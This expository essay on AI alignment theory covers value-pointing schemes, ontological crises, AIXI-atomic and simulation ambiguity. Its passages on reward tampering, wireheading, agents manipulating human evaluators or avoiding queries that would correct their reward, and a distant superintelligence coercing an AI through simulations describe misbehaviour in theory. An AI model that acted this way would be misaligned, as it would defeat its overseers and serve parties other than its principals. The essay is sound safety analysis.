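# Simulation and Ontology Ambiguity in Schemes That Point an AI at Human Values

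## Pointing an AI at a value instead of writing the value down

In a value-pointing scheme, designers pick out something in the world (a person, a recorded answer, a kind of object) and build an artificial intelligence (AI) system to take its values from that, instead of writing down what is good. One example is "do what this person would want after careful thought". Another is "make as much diamond as possible", provided that "diamond" refers to real diamonds and not to a number in the system's own memory. Such schemes belong to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend.

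The obvious alternative is to list what people value and score the system against the list. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes what tends to happen next. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does. The agent finds some simple, unintended behaviour that scores well, the designer adds a requirement, and the cycle repeats. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives two reasons to doubt that this cycle ends well: people do not know what they want, and optimisation amplifies slight differences between what they say they want and what they really want. A small error in the list may do little harm while the agent is weak, but a strong agent will search out the cases where the error raises its score.

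A pointer to a value can be short even when writing the value down would take an endless list, because the agent uses its own intelligence to fill in the detail. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to the chapter on value learning in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, collects several proposals of this kind. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's, the goal is something people talk about, and the AI treats their words as being about it. In Bostrom's own "Hail Mary", the AI adopts whatever another AI elsewhere in the universe values. Another proposal uses, as the AI's values, whatever one specific virtual human would report as his value function. These proposals have little in common except that they all use a pointer, and in each the agent has to correctly identify what it points at.

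### Pointers, referents and hypotheses

The pointer is the rule that picks something out, and the referent is what the rule picks out under a given hypothesis about the world. For example, the referent of "the tallest person in the room" depends on who is in the room, so a listener who understands the phrase perfectly may still not know who it refers to. Similarly, an AI may understand the rule that specifies its goal without knowing what the rule picks out.

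A hypothesis here is a complete account of how the agent's inputs come about. Each hypothesis has an ontology, the kinds of things and relations it uses to describe the world. One account of a lump of carbon may use atoms and bonds, another quantum fields, and both may predict the same instrument readings. In some hypotheses, called simulation hypotheses, a computation that someone else is running produces the agent's inputs.

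Theorists often study such questions using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that would have produced exactly its observations and rewards so far, given its actions, and treats each one as a possible environment. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. These weights, assigned before seeing any evidence, are called a simplicity prior because they favour hypotheses with short descriptions. AIXI then picks the action with the highest weighted average reward across the programs. No computer could run AIXI, and Demski and Garrabrant use it partly as a foil because, unlike any real machine, it stands outside its environment and exchanges signals with it through fixed channels.

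AIXI is still useful here because it shows how little a hypothesis needs to contain. Its hypotheses are programs with no code labeled "human" or "diamond", so anyone who wants AIXI to care about humans must supply a rule for finding humans in an arbitrary program. The reward is also just part of the input. *Universal agents and utility functions* compares it to bars on a screen. AIXI tries to make the bars as high as possible, but it has no way to connect them to any pattern in the environment behind the screen. A value-pointing scheme is an attempt to make that connection.

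### Description, causal role and marked data

The most familiar pointers work by description. "Diamond" picks out whatever has certain properties, such as carbon atoms in a particular lattice, and "human" picks out whatever has certain other properties. A pointer of this kind requires the agent's hypotheses to contain those properties, but it does not depend on where the agent is or how it came to exist.

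A designer can instead point to something by its causal role. For example, "whoever wrote this code" picks out a person by their place in the chain of causes that produced the agent. This kind of pointer doesn't require a theory of what people are made of. But the agent must still know which code "this code" refers to and what counts as writing it, since one person may have had the idea, another typed it, and a third copied it to the machine.

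The remaining option is to point using marked data, as in "the answer stored in this file". The designers make a record, label it, and tell the agent to take its values from what the record contains. The record is small and definite, and the designers can inspect it before they switch anything on. But the bits in the file still need to be interpreted, and there may be many copies of them.

Practical proposals combine causal roles, data and descriptions. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child learns what career to pursue by asking a parent. "Parent" picks out a person by causal role, the answer is data, and "asking" must be described before an agent could recognise an instance of it.

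### What the agent computes

Whatever kind of pointer the designers choose, the agent's decision has the same shape:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid D)\,U_{p(h)}(a)$$

Here *D* is the data the agent has seen, *h* ranges over the agent's hypotheses, and P(h | D) is the probability it gives to *h* given *D*. The pointer is *p*, and *p(h)* is what it refers to if *h* is true. The last term, U with the subscript p(h), measures how good action *a* would be in the world of *h* by the values of that referent. It counts diamonds if the pointer is to diamonds, and reflects a person's preferences if the pointer is to that person. The agent computes the weighted sum for every available action and takes the one with the highest total.

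Armstrong and colleagues reach the same structure from machine learning. In the kind of learning they recommend, the environment determines which reward function is correct. To find the probability of a given reward function, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible environment, given the agent's history, by the probability that the reward function is correct in that environment, then sums the results. The second factor corresponds to the pointer but is slightly more general, because it can leave the referent uncertain even when the environment is known.

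The two factors can fail separately. Suppose the designers tell an agent to serve "whoever wrote this code", and mean Alice, who decided what the program should do. From the records, the agent concludes there is a 20% chance that Alice typed the code and an 80% chance that a contractor did. Plan A is worth 10 by Alice's values and 0 by the contractor's, while plan B is worth 1 by Alice's values and 6 by the contractor's. Plan A scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 and plan B scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5, so the agent carries out plan B. Later it finds the contractor's invoice and becomes certain that the contractor typed the code. Plan A now scores 0 and plan B scores 6.

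This agent's beliefs are sound. They may be perfectly well calibrated, meaning that things it gives a probability of 80% turn out true about 80% of the time. The agent is right that the contractor typed the code, but *p* maps this true hypothesis to a person the designers never had in mind. As a result, the new evidence improved the agent's beliefs but doubled the margin by which it preferred the wrong plan. More data corrects P(h | D) but not *p*, because *p* is not one of the agent's beliefs about the world.

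The sum is also meaningful only if the utilities of different referents share a scale. Multiplying all of Alice's numbers by ten leaves her preferences unchanged, but in the first calculation it raises plan A from 2 to 20 and plan B only to 6.8, so plan A beats plan B. The agent can't learn from observation which scaling is right, so the designers have to choose that too.

The agent may be unable to learn *p* as well. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes this limit in a design that infers the user's intended reward function directly from what the user does and says. The agent needs to know how the intended function gives rise to the user's behaviour. But it never observes that function, or the rewards that follow from it, so it cannot learn the relation from data within the model, and the designer must specify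 it. Armstrong and colleagues likewise acknowledge that "asking" and "parent" still need definitions, and say that defining them is far beyond the scope of their paper.

### Why a tamper-proof agent may still have the wrong goal

A misdirected pointer is a different problem from reward tampering, which is easily confused with it and has a much larger literature. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" to mean an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. In their example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user's square, which corrects it. Other squares switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between minus one and plus one. An ordinary reward-maximising agent switches both to plus one and then collects everything.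 This breaks the link between its reward and the task, but what counts as a diamond is never in question, because the grid's designers specified which square holds one.

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, sorts agents by how they judge plans. A standard reinforcement learner, such as AIXI, chooses the plan that it predicts will bring the most reward. If its programmers reward it by pressing a button whenever they like what they see, seizing the button is a better plan than working out what they like. An observation-utility agent, a design Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, uses its current evaluator to score the expected outcome of each plan, rather than predicting what the evaluator will output later. If a plan involves breaking into the evaluator and setting it to maximum, the current evaluator gives that plan a low score, because only a number has changed and nothing of value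 has happened. Demski and Garrabrant observe that designers can keep patching a reward-maximising agent while it works against each patch, and that changing the design removes the problem.

This removes what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading (an older term for an agent seizing its own reward signal). The hard problem remains, because the evaluator must still contain an account of what people want. If it measures how much a human likes the outcome, the agent has a reason to manipulate the human. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that has correctly located value in human beings could hand out the drug, because people on it are much easier to satisfy. Demski also considers agents that seek human approval for each action instead of planning towards approval overall. Such agents would have much less reason to use the drug,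 but designers would still have to trust a learned model of human judgement and compete with systems that plan ahead.

A learning agent of Dewey's type has a related weakness. It carries many candidate utility functions, and its history of actions and observations determines how probable each one is. *Value learners & wireheading* stresses that this updating is an abstract process, so the agent cannot physically tamper with it. But the agent can still influence the probabilities through its actions, which are part of the history. Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on their career example, in which a banker gets 10 points for reaching money and a doctor gets 1 point for reaching a stethoscope. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. It kept giving banking half the weight, went straight for the money and credited itself with 4.9 points,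 though it had earned −0.1 by the correct reward function.

Their remedy is to tie the goal to a fact that the agent cannot alter. For example, the agent could be told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, or the reward that the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. Telling it to maximise what the envelope will contain in an hour would not work, because the agent can write the note itself. The formula above applies the remedy, since the action *a* does not appear in *p(h)*. An agent that follows the formula cannot improve its score by changing what the goal refers to, but it may still serve the contractor.

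Demski gives an example in which the pointer fails even though nobody tampers with anything. Designers want an AI to build bridges, so they show it many recorded cases labelled as successful bridge-building or not. If the AI learns to classify its camera images, it can satisfy the classifier by playing a video of a bridge in front of the lens. The designers therefore have it first learn a model of the physical world, then learn which states of that model count as building a bridge. Playing the video no longer works, because the model contains no bridge. But the labels can also be read so that "building a bridge" means being one of the physical situations that humans recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system. That reading fits the examples at least as well as the intended one, and better wherever a human mislabelled a case.

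This problem differs from ordinary overfitting, which a reader of the post asked about. If a system has only seen pianos in a green room and concludes that playing the piano requires a green room, its designers can move the piano to a blue room. Here, they cannot produce a labelled example that nobody has labelled, or mark one example as both right and wrong, to separate the two readings. Demski tentatively suggests that people also judge invented cases set in imaginary worlds without human labellers. For that to work, the AI would have to explain its model of the world in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

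In the bridge case, the agent's description of the world stays fixed and the agent knows where it is. Neither is guaranteed. Under ontology ambiguity, the agent comes to describe the world in terms the pointer wasn't written for, so a goal about diamonds, for example, may match nothing in the new description or several different things. Under simulation ambiguity, the agent cannot tell whether it and its users are inside a computation that someone else is running, so the same pointer may pick out the users under one hypothesis and the simulators under another.

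## How a goal loses its object when the agent's picture of the world changes

When a learning agent replaces its model of the world with a better one, the new model may not contain the thing the agent's goal is about. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The agent cannot plan until it resolves the crisis, because it has no way to score the outcomes of its plans. People go through something similar. The page *Ontological Crisis* on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this discussion, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that aims which rested on that faith no longer make sense.

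In de Blanc's example, an agent learns classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The movement of atoms determines the temperature, so the designer defines the goal in terms of moving atoms. Then the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental and have no sharp boundaries. Its new model may contain nothing labelled "atom". The region still has a temperature, but the agent no longer has the terms the designer used to define its goal.

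### Which agents face the problem

An agent faces an ontological crisis only if its goal refers to states or objects in its own model and it can replace that model. A designer could prevent this by forbidding new models, but de Blanc observes that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. The designer also can't simply wait and write the goal for the final model, because assigning utilities by hand requires understanding the model, and people usually understand a model they designed far better than one a machine learned from experience.

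Another way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over percepts, the agent's raw inputs. The agent's model of physics may change from atoms to fields, but the set of possible input sequences stays the same, so a goal about inputs never needs translating. AIXI's goal of maximizing reward is defined this way.

Designers care about the world, but an agent whose goal is defined over its inputs may manipulate whatever system produces them, as the bridge-building AI could by playing a video in front of its lens. De Blanc therefore keeps the goal about the world and looks for a systematic way to translate it when the agent's picture of the world changes.

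### Translating a goal from one model to another

His method applies to finite state models, which have a fixed list of states that the agent never observes directly. After each action, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the new state produces an observation with some probability. For each action *x*, a matrix T with superscript *x* contains the probabilities of moving between states, with column *j* giving the probabilities of moving from state *j* to each state. A matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one.

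The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. It need not match each new state to a single old state, and may instead spread it over several with different probabilities. The value of new state *j* is then the average value of the old states it matches:

$$U_1(j)=\sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U_0(i)$$

To choose φ, de Blanc uses only the structure of the two models and ignores the names of the states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they nearly have the same structure, φ should nearly do so. He expects old and new models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality. He also introduces a second map, written ψ here, that goes from old states to new ones. He then looks for the pair of maps that minimises

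$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in both terms that contain A, which conflicts with the paper's text and with the sizes of the matrices.) D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when the two agree and grows large when the approximation gives little probability to something that in fact happens. The expression ψTφ means translating a new state into the old model, taking the action there, and translating the result back. With a good pair of maps, the result agrees with what the new model predicts directly, and the same holds in the opposite direction.

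De Blanc tests this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and it can step left or right. It sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end. De Blanc's program started from random maps and repeatedly made small changes that lowered the total. The runs ended at several different maps, and he reports the best of ten runs.

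To see what the program scores, suppose the agent steps left from new square 5. The map φ matches new square 5 to old square 4, a step left there leads to old square 3, and ψ translates this back as new square 4 with probability 0.715 and new square 3 with probability 0.283. New square 4 is correct, so this step adds −ln 0.715, or about 0.34, to the total. A step left from new square 4 adds more, about 1.31, because the maps give the correct square a probability of only 0.270. A four-square corridor can't reproduce every move in a five-square one, so even the best maps leave some error.

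The table shows the map φ and the values that follow from it, with de Blanc's goal in the third column. The last two columns apply the same map to goals he did not consider: standing on the old third square, and getting as far right as possible, with the four old squares worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| New square | Matching old square | Right end | Old third square | As far right as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
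| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | 1.495 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The answer for de Blanc's goal is intuitive, but the old third square is a harder case. It was both third from the left and second from the right in the four-square corridor, and those are different squares in the five-square corridor. The map gives full value to the square second from the right and half value to the one third from the left. A designer who had been counting from the left would disagree, and the original goal doesn't determine which square should get full value.

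### Where the translation stops giving a clear answer

The method can also produce an exact tie. Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond in the sealed box" and "glass in the sealed box", which look the same to the agent and respond the same way to all its actions. The new model has the same two states. One candidate map matches diamond to diamond, and another matches diamond to glass. Both maps get the same score because every term in de Blanc's total depends only on observations and the effects of actions. The agent may end up wanting glass, and no further search will correct it.

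Another difficulty is that φ must match every new state to some mixture of old ones, even when none of them fits. For example, someone who thinks of minds as indivisible souls has no state for a mind that an injury has partly changed. Under φ, the injured mind gets the value of whichever old states it most resembles in behaviour, whether or not anyone cares about the resemblance.

Thomas Colthurst's 2018 critique of the paper, also listed on LessWrong, imagines a line of ten positions that turns out to have a hundred. If each group of ten new positions matches one old position, an agent that wanted to get to the far end will be indifferent among the last ten new positions. A reader replied that φ can spread a new state over several old ones, which smooths out such steps. The corridor example supports this reply, since the value in the last column of the table rises at every square, though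 unevenly, by 1, then about 0.5 twice, then 1 again.

Colthurst would choose the new utility function using further preferences about utility functions, such as preferences for smoothness, symmetry and simplicity. The designer has to supply these preferences, which leaves the designer with part of the problem. In his example, a robot that avoids gambling with one resource discovers another. Its old goal doesn't determine whether it should gamble with the new resource, and Colthurst says there is no predetermined right answer.

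De Blanc calls his procedure ad hoc, says it is not computationally tractable for large models, and leaves open what to do about continuous models or an agent that gets new sensors. In the 2011 discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it was too early to look for specific algorithms because choosing an ontology already involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose value can change when the two distributions are swapped. The paper specifies which distribution counts as the true one in each comparison but gives no reason for preferring this measure to others.

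The corridor is also an easy case, because the new model only divides the old one more finely. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification, which people treat as one problem, is many problems of different difficulty, and it puts changes of granularity in their own category. De Blanc's method also assumes that both models can be written out as lists of states, but AIXI's hypotheses do not come in that form.

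### Why AIXI cannot find diamonds in its own hypotheses

To study the difficulty without the complications of human values, Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, poses the open problem of describing a program that, given vast computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The program's score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, measured by a clock moving with each atom.

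With such a definition, the designer need not worry about leaving out some subtle part of what people value, and the program has little room to find something that scores well but isn't diamond. Yudkowsky also describes a simpler version in which the agent runs on a computer outside the physical world and meets no other agents that predict its choices. He thinks the main difficulty left is probably identifying diamonds in the agent's model. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the problem people really care about.

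AIXI seems a natural starting point because it has unlimited computing power. To make it maximize diamond, a designer would replace its reward with a function that reads each program AIXI considers and returns the amount of diamond in it. The designer knows what a program's outputs mean, because they predict the bits coming from, say, a webcam, but nothing else in the program has an agreed meaning.

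Suppose one of these programs contains a perfect simulation of every atom on Earth. It might store their positions as coordinates, as waves, or in a compressed form that no human has ever used. Another program that makes identical predictions might store everything differently. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, calls this difficulty "unknown representation," meaning that people may know exactly what diamond is and still not know how to find it in the agent's model.

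A program might even simulate a large universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves, and use that civilisation's guesses to predict the webcam. To count the diamonds around AIXI, the utility function would have to find the civilisation, decode its members' thoughts and identify their concept of diamond. Even then, it could get the count only if they had worked it out. No general rule could do this for every program that predicts well.

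### An agent that can imagine only atoms

The obvious response is to give up some generality and write all the hypotheses in a form that people can read. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic, whose designers know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They let the agent consider only universes made of classical atoms, and they choose the code it uses to describe them. The code gives each atom's type, with type 6 meaning carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function is then easy to write, because it only has to count the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

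The designers in the thought experiment remove two other obstacles. Classical physics cannot explain some ordinary phenomena, such as the light that hot objects give off, so the designers add special rules to reproduce whatever they have observed. They also tell the agent where it is. Every universe it considers contains a single enormously powerful computer, on which the agent runs, and a fixed rule translates simulated light striking the webcam into predicted inputs.

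The designers then switch the agent on in the actual universe, which is not made of classical atoms. At first the agent does well, since the special rules cover everything the designers knew. Then it sees the results of quantum experiments. A physicist would conclude that atoms have parts that obey quantum laws, but AIXI-atomic cannot, because no universe it can consider has quantum laws as its basic physics.

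A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the agent keeps its simple picture of atoms and adds each surprising result as a separate exception, and each exception takes 20 bits, then a thousand surprising results add 20,000 bits. Suppose that 10,000 bits are enough to describe a giant computer, built of classical atoms, that runs a simulation of quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. This hypothesis predicts all thousand results and every later one without any added bits. It outweighs the list of exceptions by a factor of 2 to the power of 10,000, and each new surprising result widens the gap.

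The agent therefore comes to believe that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating the quantum world the agent observes. It still believes that its webcam is made of classical atoms, because its fixed translation rule requires it to. To the agent, a diamond in the laboratory is a pattern in the computer's memory, so the utility function does not count it. The function counts type-6 atoms in the outer universe that contains the computer. AIXI-atomic will choose whatever actions it expects to increase the amount of diamond there. Arbital does not predict what these actions would be, but the agent would have no reason to make diamonds in the laboratory unless doing so affected the outer universe.

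Arbital also describes the same behaviour in terms of what the agent cares about. Imagine a second agent that does consider universes made of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, but gives every outcome in them the same utility *c*. Its total for an action *a* splits into two parts:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid D)\,U_h(a)=P(\text{quark universes}\mid D)\,c+\sum_{h\ \text{atomic}}P(h\mid D)\,U_h(a)$$

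The quark-universe part of the expected utility is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. Suppose this agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a quark universe. Plan A would produce a million tonnes of ordinary diamond in a quark universe and nothing in an atomic one. Plan B would produce nothing in a quark universe and one gram in an atomic one. If *c* is zero and a gram of diamond is worth 1, plan A scores 0 and plan B scores 0.000001, so the agent carries out plan B. AIXI-atomic's designers set the probability of quark universes to zero, which leads to the same choice.

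AIXI-atomic comes to believe in a simulation because its ontology doesn't match the world. Quantum experiments are not in themselves evidence of a simulation, but the agent can only express quantum physics as something a computer made of atoms is calculating. This case differs from simulations designed to mislead an agent, because nobody has deceived AIXI-atomic and the outer universe need not contain anyone who built the computer for a purpose. The same problem can arise without an ontology of atoms, whenever an agent's language is rich enough to describe a computer running the true physics but has no simpler way to describe that physics.

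Today's designers would include quantum mechanics, so this exact mistake need not happen. But quantum field theory is only about a century old, and a more fundamental theory may underlie it. Arbital recommends designs that do not assume anyone knows the fundamental ontology during development. If a design depends on that assumption, its builders should at least mark it clearly.

### Rebinding the goal

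A more sensible reaction to the quantum experiments would be for the agent to decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and that a bond had always been a sharing of electrons. It could then redefine the terms of its goal to match and carry on making diamonds. The utility rebinding problem is to find a rule that produces this behaviour.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares a change in an agent's picture of the world to a change in astronomical theory. A new theory still has to explain why the Sun appears to rise and set, and it should not normally predict a sky that looks different from the one people already see. Similarly, learning what carbon atoms consist of should not normally make an agent stop caring about diamonds. This principle describes the desired result but does not give designers a rule for producing it.

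Arbital states that there are no candidate formulas for utility rebinding. De Blanc's map φ is arguably such a formula, since it converts a utility function on an old model into one on a new model. But it only works for small models whose states somebody has already written out, and nobody has done this for the programs AIXI considers. The agent could instead ask its programmers what they meant, but then it would have to find the programmers in its new model too. Rebinding may also raise questions that didn't arise under the old goal, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

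Arbital argues that this problem should arise long before a machine overturns physics. No real machine could track every atom around it. It would need a model of the world with several levels, and would think about wings when designing an aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor. Such an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything new about what diamonds are.

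For example, suppose that an agent represents a one-gram diamond as a list of about 5 × 10²² carbon atoms and their bonds. It later replaces the list with the single entry "carbon lattice, one gram". It has learned nothing new about physics, and its predictions stay the same. But under a utility function that counts listed carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, the diamond's score falls from about 5 × 10²² to zero. An agent that keeps improving its own model might make changes like this every day.

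### An agent that never gives up its first ontology

In an October 2011 LessWrong post, Stuart Armstrong considered what happens when an agent rebinds its goal incorrectly after its model of the world changes. He thought the agent was very unlikely to lose its understanding of the world entirely, since its own observations and reasoning would have caused the change. He worried less about a thoroughly scrambled goal, which people might notice, than about one that stayed close to the original. He considered the old goal plus a lot of noise the most dangerous result.

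A reader replied that the agent Armstrong had in mind would never have such a crisis. If designers write its prior and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent has no other ontology to move to. When the world doesn't fit that ontology, the agent will either grow more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, use the same ontology to build a model of its observations. Either way, the utility function still applies as before. The reader added that a goal written by humans might then no longer correspond to reality as they intended.

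The corridor can illustrate the confused agent. Suppose the agent can consider only the four-square corridor, and believes that each step has a 1% chance of leaving it where it was. It starts at the left end, steps right three times and expects to see the right end. In the five-square corridor, it sees that it is still in the middle. It had given this about a 3% chance, and concludes that it must have slipped. If the same thing happens on a second crossing, it will have seen two results that it gave a combined chance of about 0.09%. However often it crosses, it will blame an unlikely run of slips, because a longer corridor isn't among its hypotheses. Its goal survives in this case, because one more step takes it to the right end, where the designers wanted it to go.

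AIXI-atomic pursues the wrong goal without ever facing an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, where the agent cannot evaluate anything until it translates its utility function into a new ontology. AIXI-atomic never replaces its ontology, and its utility function always counts type-6 atoms. It may be harder to catch than an agent in crisis, because it keeps planning competently and its designers would find the utility function just as they wrote it.

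The objection doesn't apply to an agent that recodes its own model to save effort, as any realistic agent would have to, unless its designers keep the goal in a separate, fixed vocabulary. They could let the agent predict with any model but have it judge outcomes only in the original terms. But the agent would then need to translate its predictions into those terms, which is what de Blanc's φ does. The reader also thought it quite unlikely that designers would specify a prior and a utility function over the same ontology.

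AIXI and AIXI-atomic show why a fixed ontology is hard to choose. If the ontology allows every program as a hypothesis, the agent can represent the true physics directly, but the designers can't write a utility function that identifies diamonds in that representation. They can write one if the ontology allows only hypotheses that people can read, but then the agent may have to represent the real world as a simulation inside some other world. An ontology that was both readable and suited to the true physics would avoid both problems, but the designers would have to choose it before they knew the true physics.

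The reader was more hopeful about realistic agents. He argued that they must extend their values to new situations long before any crisis, and that if this goes well early on, it is overwhelmingly likely to keep going well. Arbital's point about efficient representations gives this some support. If an agent often recodes its model, its designers will see many small cases of rebinding while the agent is still weak, and can check after each one that it still recognises a diamond. AIXI-atomic would give its designers no such chance, because it makes ordinary diamonds until the quantum evidence arrives and then stops valuing them.

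## How a goal shifts to the wrong object when the agent may be simulated

AIXI-atomic came to believe in a simulation because it had no other way to describe the true physics. An agent that understands physics very well may still wonder whether it is in a simulation, because a simulation could supply exactly the same inputs as the real world. If its goal refers to whoever caused those inputs, the agent will also be unsure whom to serve.

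### Harmless duplicates and deliberate simulations

Some doubts of this kind make no difference to what the agent does. Suppose the universe is so large that it contains three exact copies of a laboratory, each with its own Alice and its own AI. An AI told to serve "whoever wrote this code" can't tell which Alice that is. This is location ambiguity, uncertainty about which of several matching people is meant. But the three Alices want the same things from the AI in front of them. If plan A is worth 10 to each Alice and plan B is worth 1, the AI would choose plan A whether or not it knew its location.

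A simulation can be just as harmless. Suppose historians in a larger civilisation run a copy of the laboratory to learn what its AI would have done. The pointer might pick out the historians, since they put the code into the simulation. But they only want an accurate record, so no plan serves them better than the one the AI would have followed anyway.

This becomes a problem when the simulators want something else. Under a malign simulation hypothesis, they arranged the simulation to influence what the agent does in the unsimulated world. They don't need to send a signal there, because an unsimulated agent that receives the same inputs as a simulated one and reasons in the same way will make the same decision. So if the simulated agent has a reason to serve the simulators, the unsimulated agent will act on that reason too.

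### When the simulators outweigh the programmers

Suppose an agent has the goal "serve whoever wrote your code". It assigns a probability of 0.3 to being in the real world, where the programmers it can see wrote the code, and 0.7 to being in a simulation, where it counts the simulators as the code's authors.

| Action | Worth if real | Worth if simulated | Expected value | Expected value if the simulated stake is 1 |
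|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the visible programmers | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Serve the simulators | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |

The agent serves the simulators because the odds favor them 7 to 3. Its beliefs may all be correct, since seven in ten agents with its inputs may in fact be in simulations. The agent that worked for the contractor instead of Alice was in a similar position, but an invoice could show who had typed the code. Further evidence may not show whether this agent is in a simulation, because the simulators can copy whatever evidence the real world would provide.

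The last column shows what happens if the value at stake in the simulated case falls from 10 to 1. The agent still thinks it is probably in a simulation, but it now serves the visible programmers, by 3 to 0.7. In general, let *q* be the probability of being in a simulation, V with subscript R the value of serving the programmers if the world is real, and V with subscript S the value of serving the simulators if it isn't. If each action is worthless in the other case, the agent serves the simulators when

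$$q\,V_S>(1-q)\,V_R$$

If the probability of simulation, *q*, is 0.7 and the real-world stake is 10, the choice changes when the simulated stake exceeds about 4.3. If *q* rises to 0.999, the threshold falls to about 0.01. A low simulated stake therefore protects the programmers only while *q* stays moderate. The two stakes also need a common scale, as Alice's and the contractor's values did.

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, gives a reason to expect that less is at stake if the agent is simulated. A young civilisation in the unsimulated world may eventually control a large part of its universe, whereas people in a simulation that takes little compute control only the resources the simulators give them. An agent that weighs outcomes by their size should therefore mostly act as if its world is real, even when it thinks this is unlikely.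 Matolcsi allows an exception, because simulators with vast resources could reward the agent in their own universe.

He also describes an AI that ignores the stakes. Humanity is deciding whether to fight an alien civilisation or accept its territorial demands, and asks an oracle, a system that only makes predictions, how likely the president is to approve of the decision ten years later. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation that takes little computation and contains only the oracle's inputs. It reasons that the simulators probably have values closer to the aliens', and so will show it an approving president only if humanity gives in.

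Suppose a real president would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.2, and the oracle again gives 0.7 to being in a simulation. The oracle then predicts approval after war with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and approval after giving in with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76, so humanity gives in. The lower stake can't correct this answer, because the oracle reports only how likely an observation is, and a correct prediction counts the same in a simulation as in the real world.

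### How simulators could make themselves the likeliest cause

The example assumes the figure of 0.7, but Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how someone far away could push it much higher. Yudkowsky, the page's lead editor, credits Christiano with identifying the problem as a security risk, and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general version in which a friendly AI uses simulations to influence an unfriendly one. Christiano declined the credit because he thought many people had seen the problem before he wrote about it.

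Suppose a distant superintelligence targets an AI that identifies its programmers as the causes of the keystrokes it receives, and tries to do what they really want. The superintelligence simulates a million AIs that this AI can't distinguish from itself. If the AI gives equal weight to every AI it might be, it assigns a probability of about one in a million to being in the real world. In the earlier example, the visible programmers would then be outweighed even with the lower simulated stake, by 1 to about 0.00001.

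The harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, which never interacts with the AI directly. The AI predicts that a superintelligence would run such simulations and infers that it is probably in one. But the superintelligence gains from running them only if its choice is correlated with the AI's prediction. Yudkowsky therefore supposes that it uses a logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were determining the result of its reasoning wherever someone else runs or predicts that reasoning.

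The superintelligence would prefer the AI to expect the simulations without having to run them. An AI with a good enough model would know if it didn't run them, so it has to. The resources this takes are small compared with what it could gain, which is control over everything the AI and its successors could ever reach.

According to Arbital, the attack would probably work by default if the AI reasons about the causes of its inputs as part of the world it inhabits, and thinks that distant superintelligences probably use such decision theories and care about what happens here. A change in the AI's beliefs about its surroundings must also be able to redirect its goal. This is possible if the goal points to "my programmers", but may not be if the goal is defined directly over inputs.

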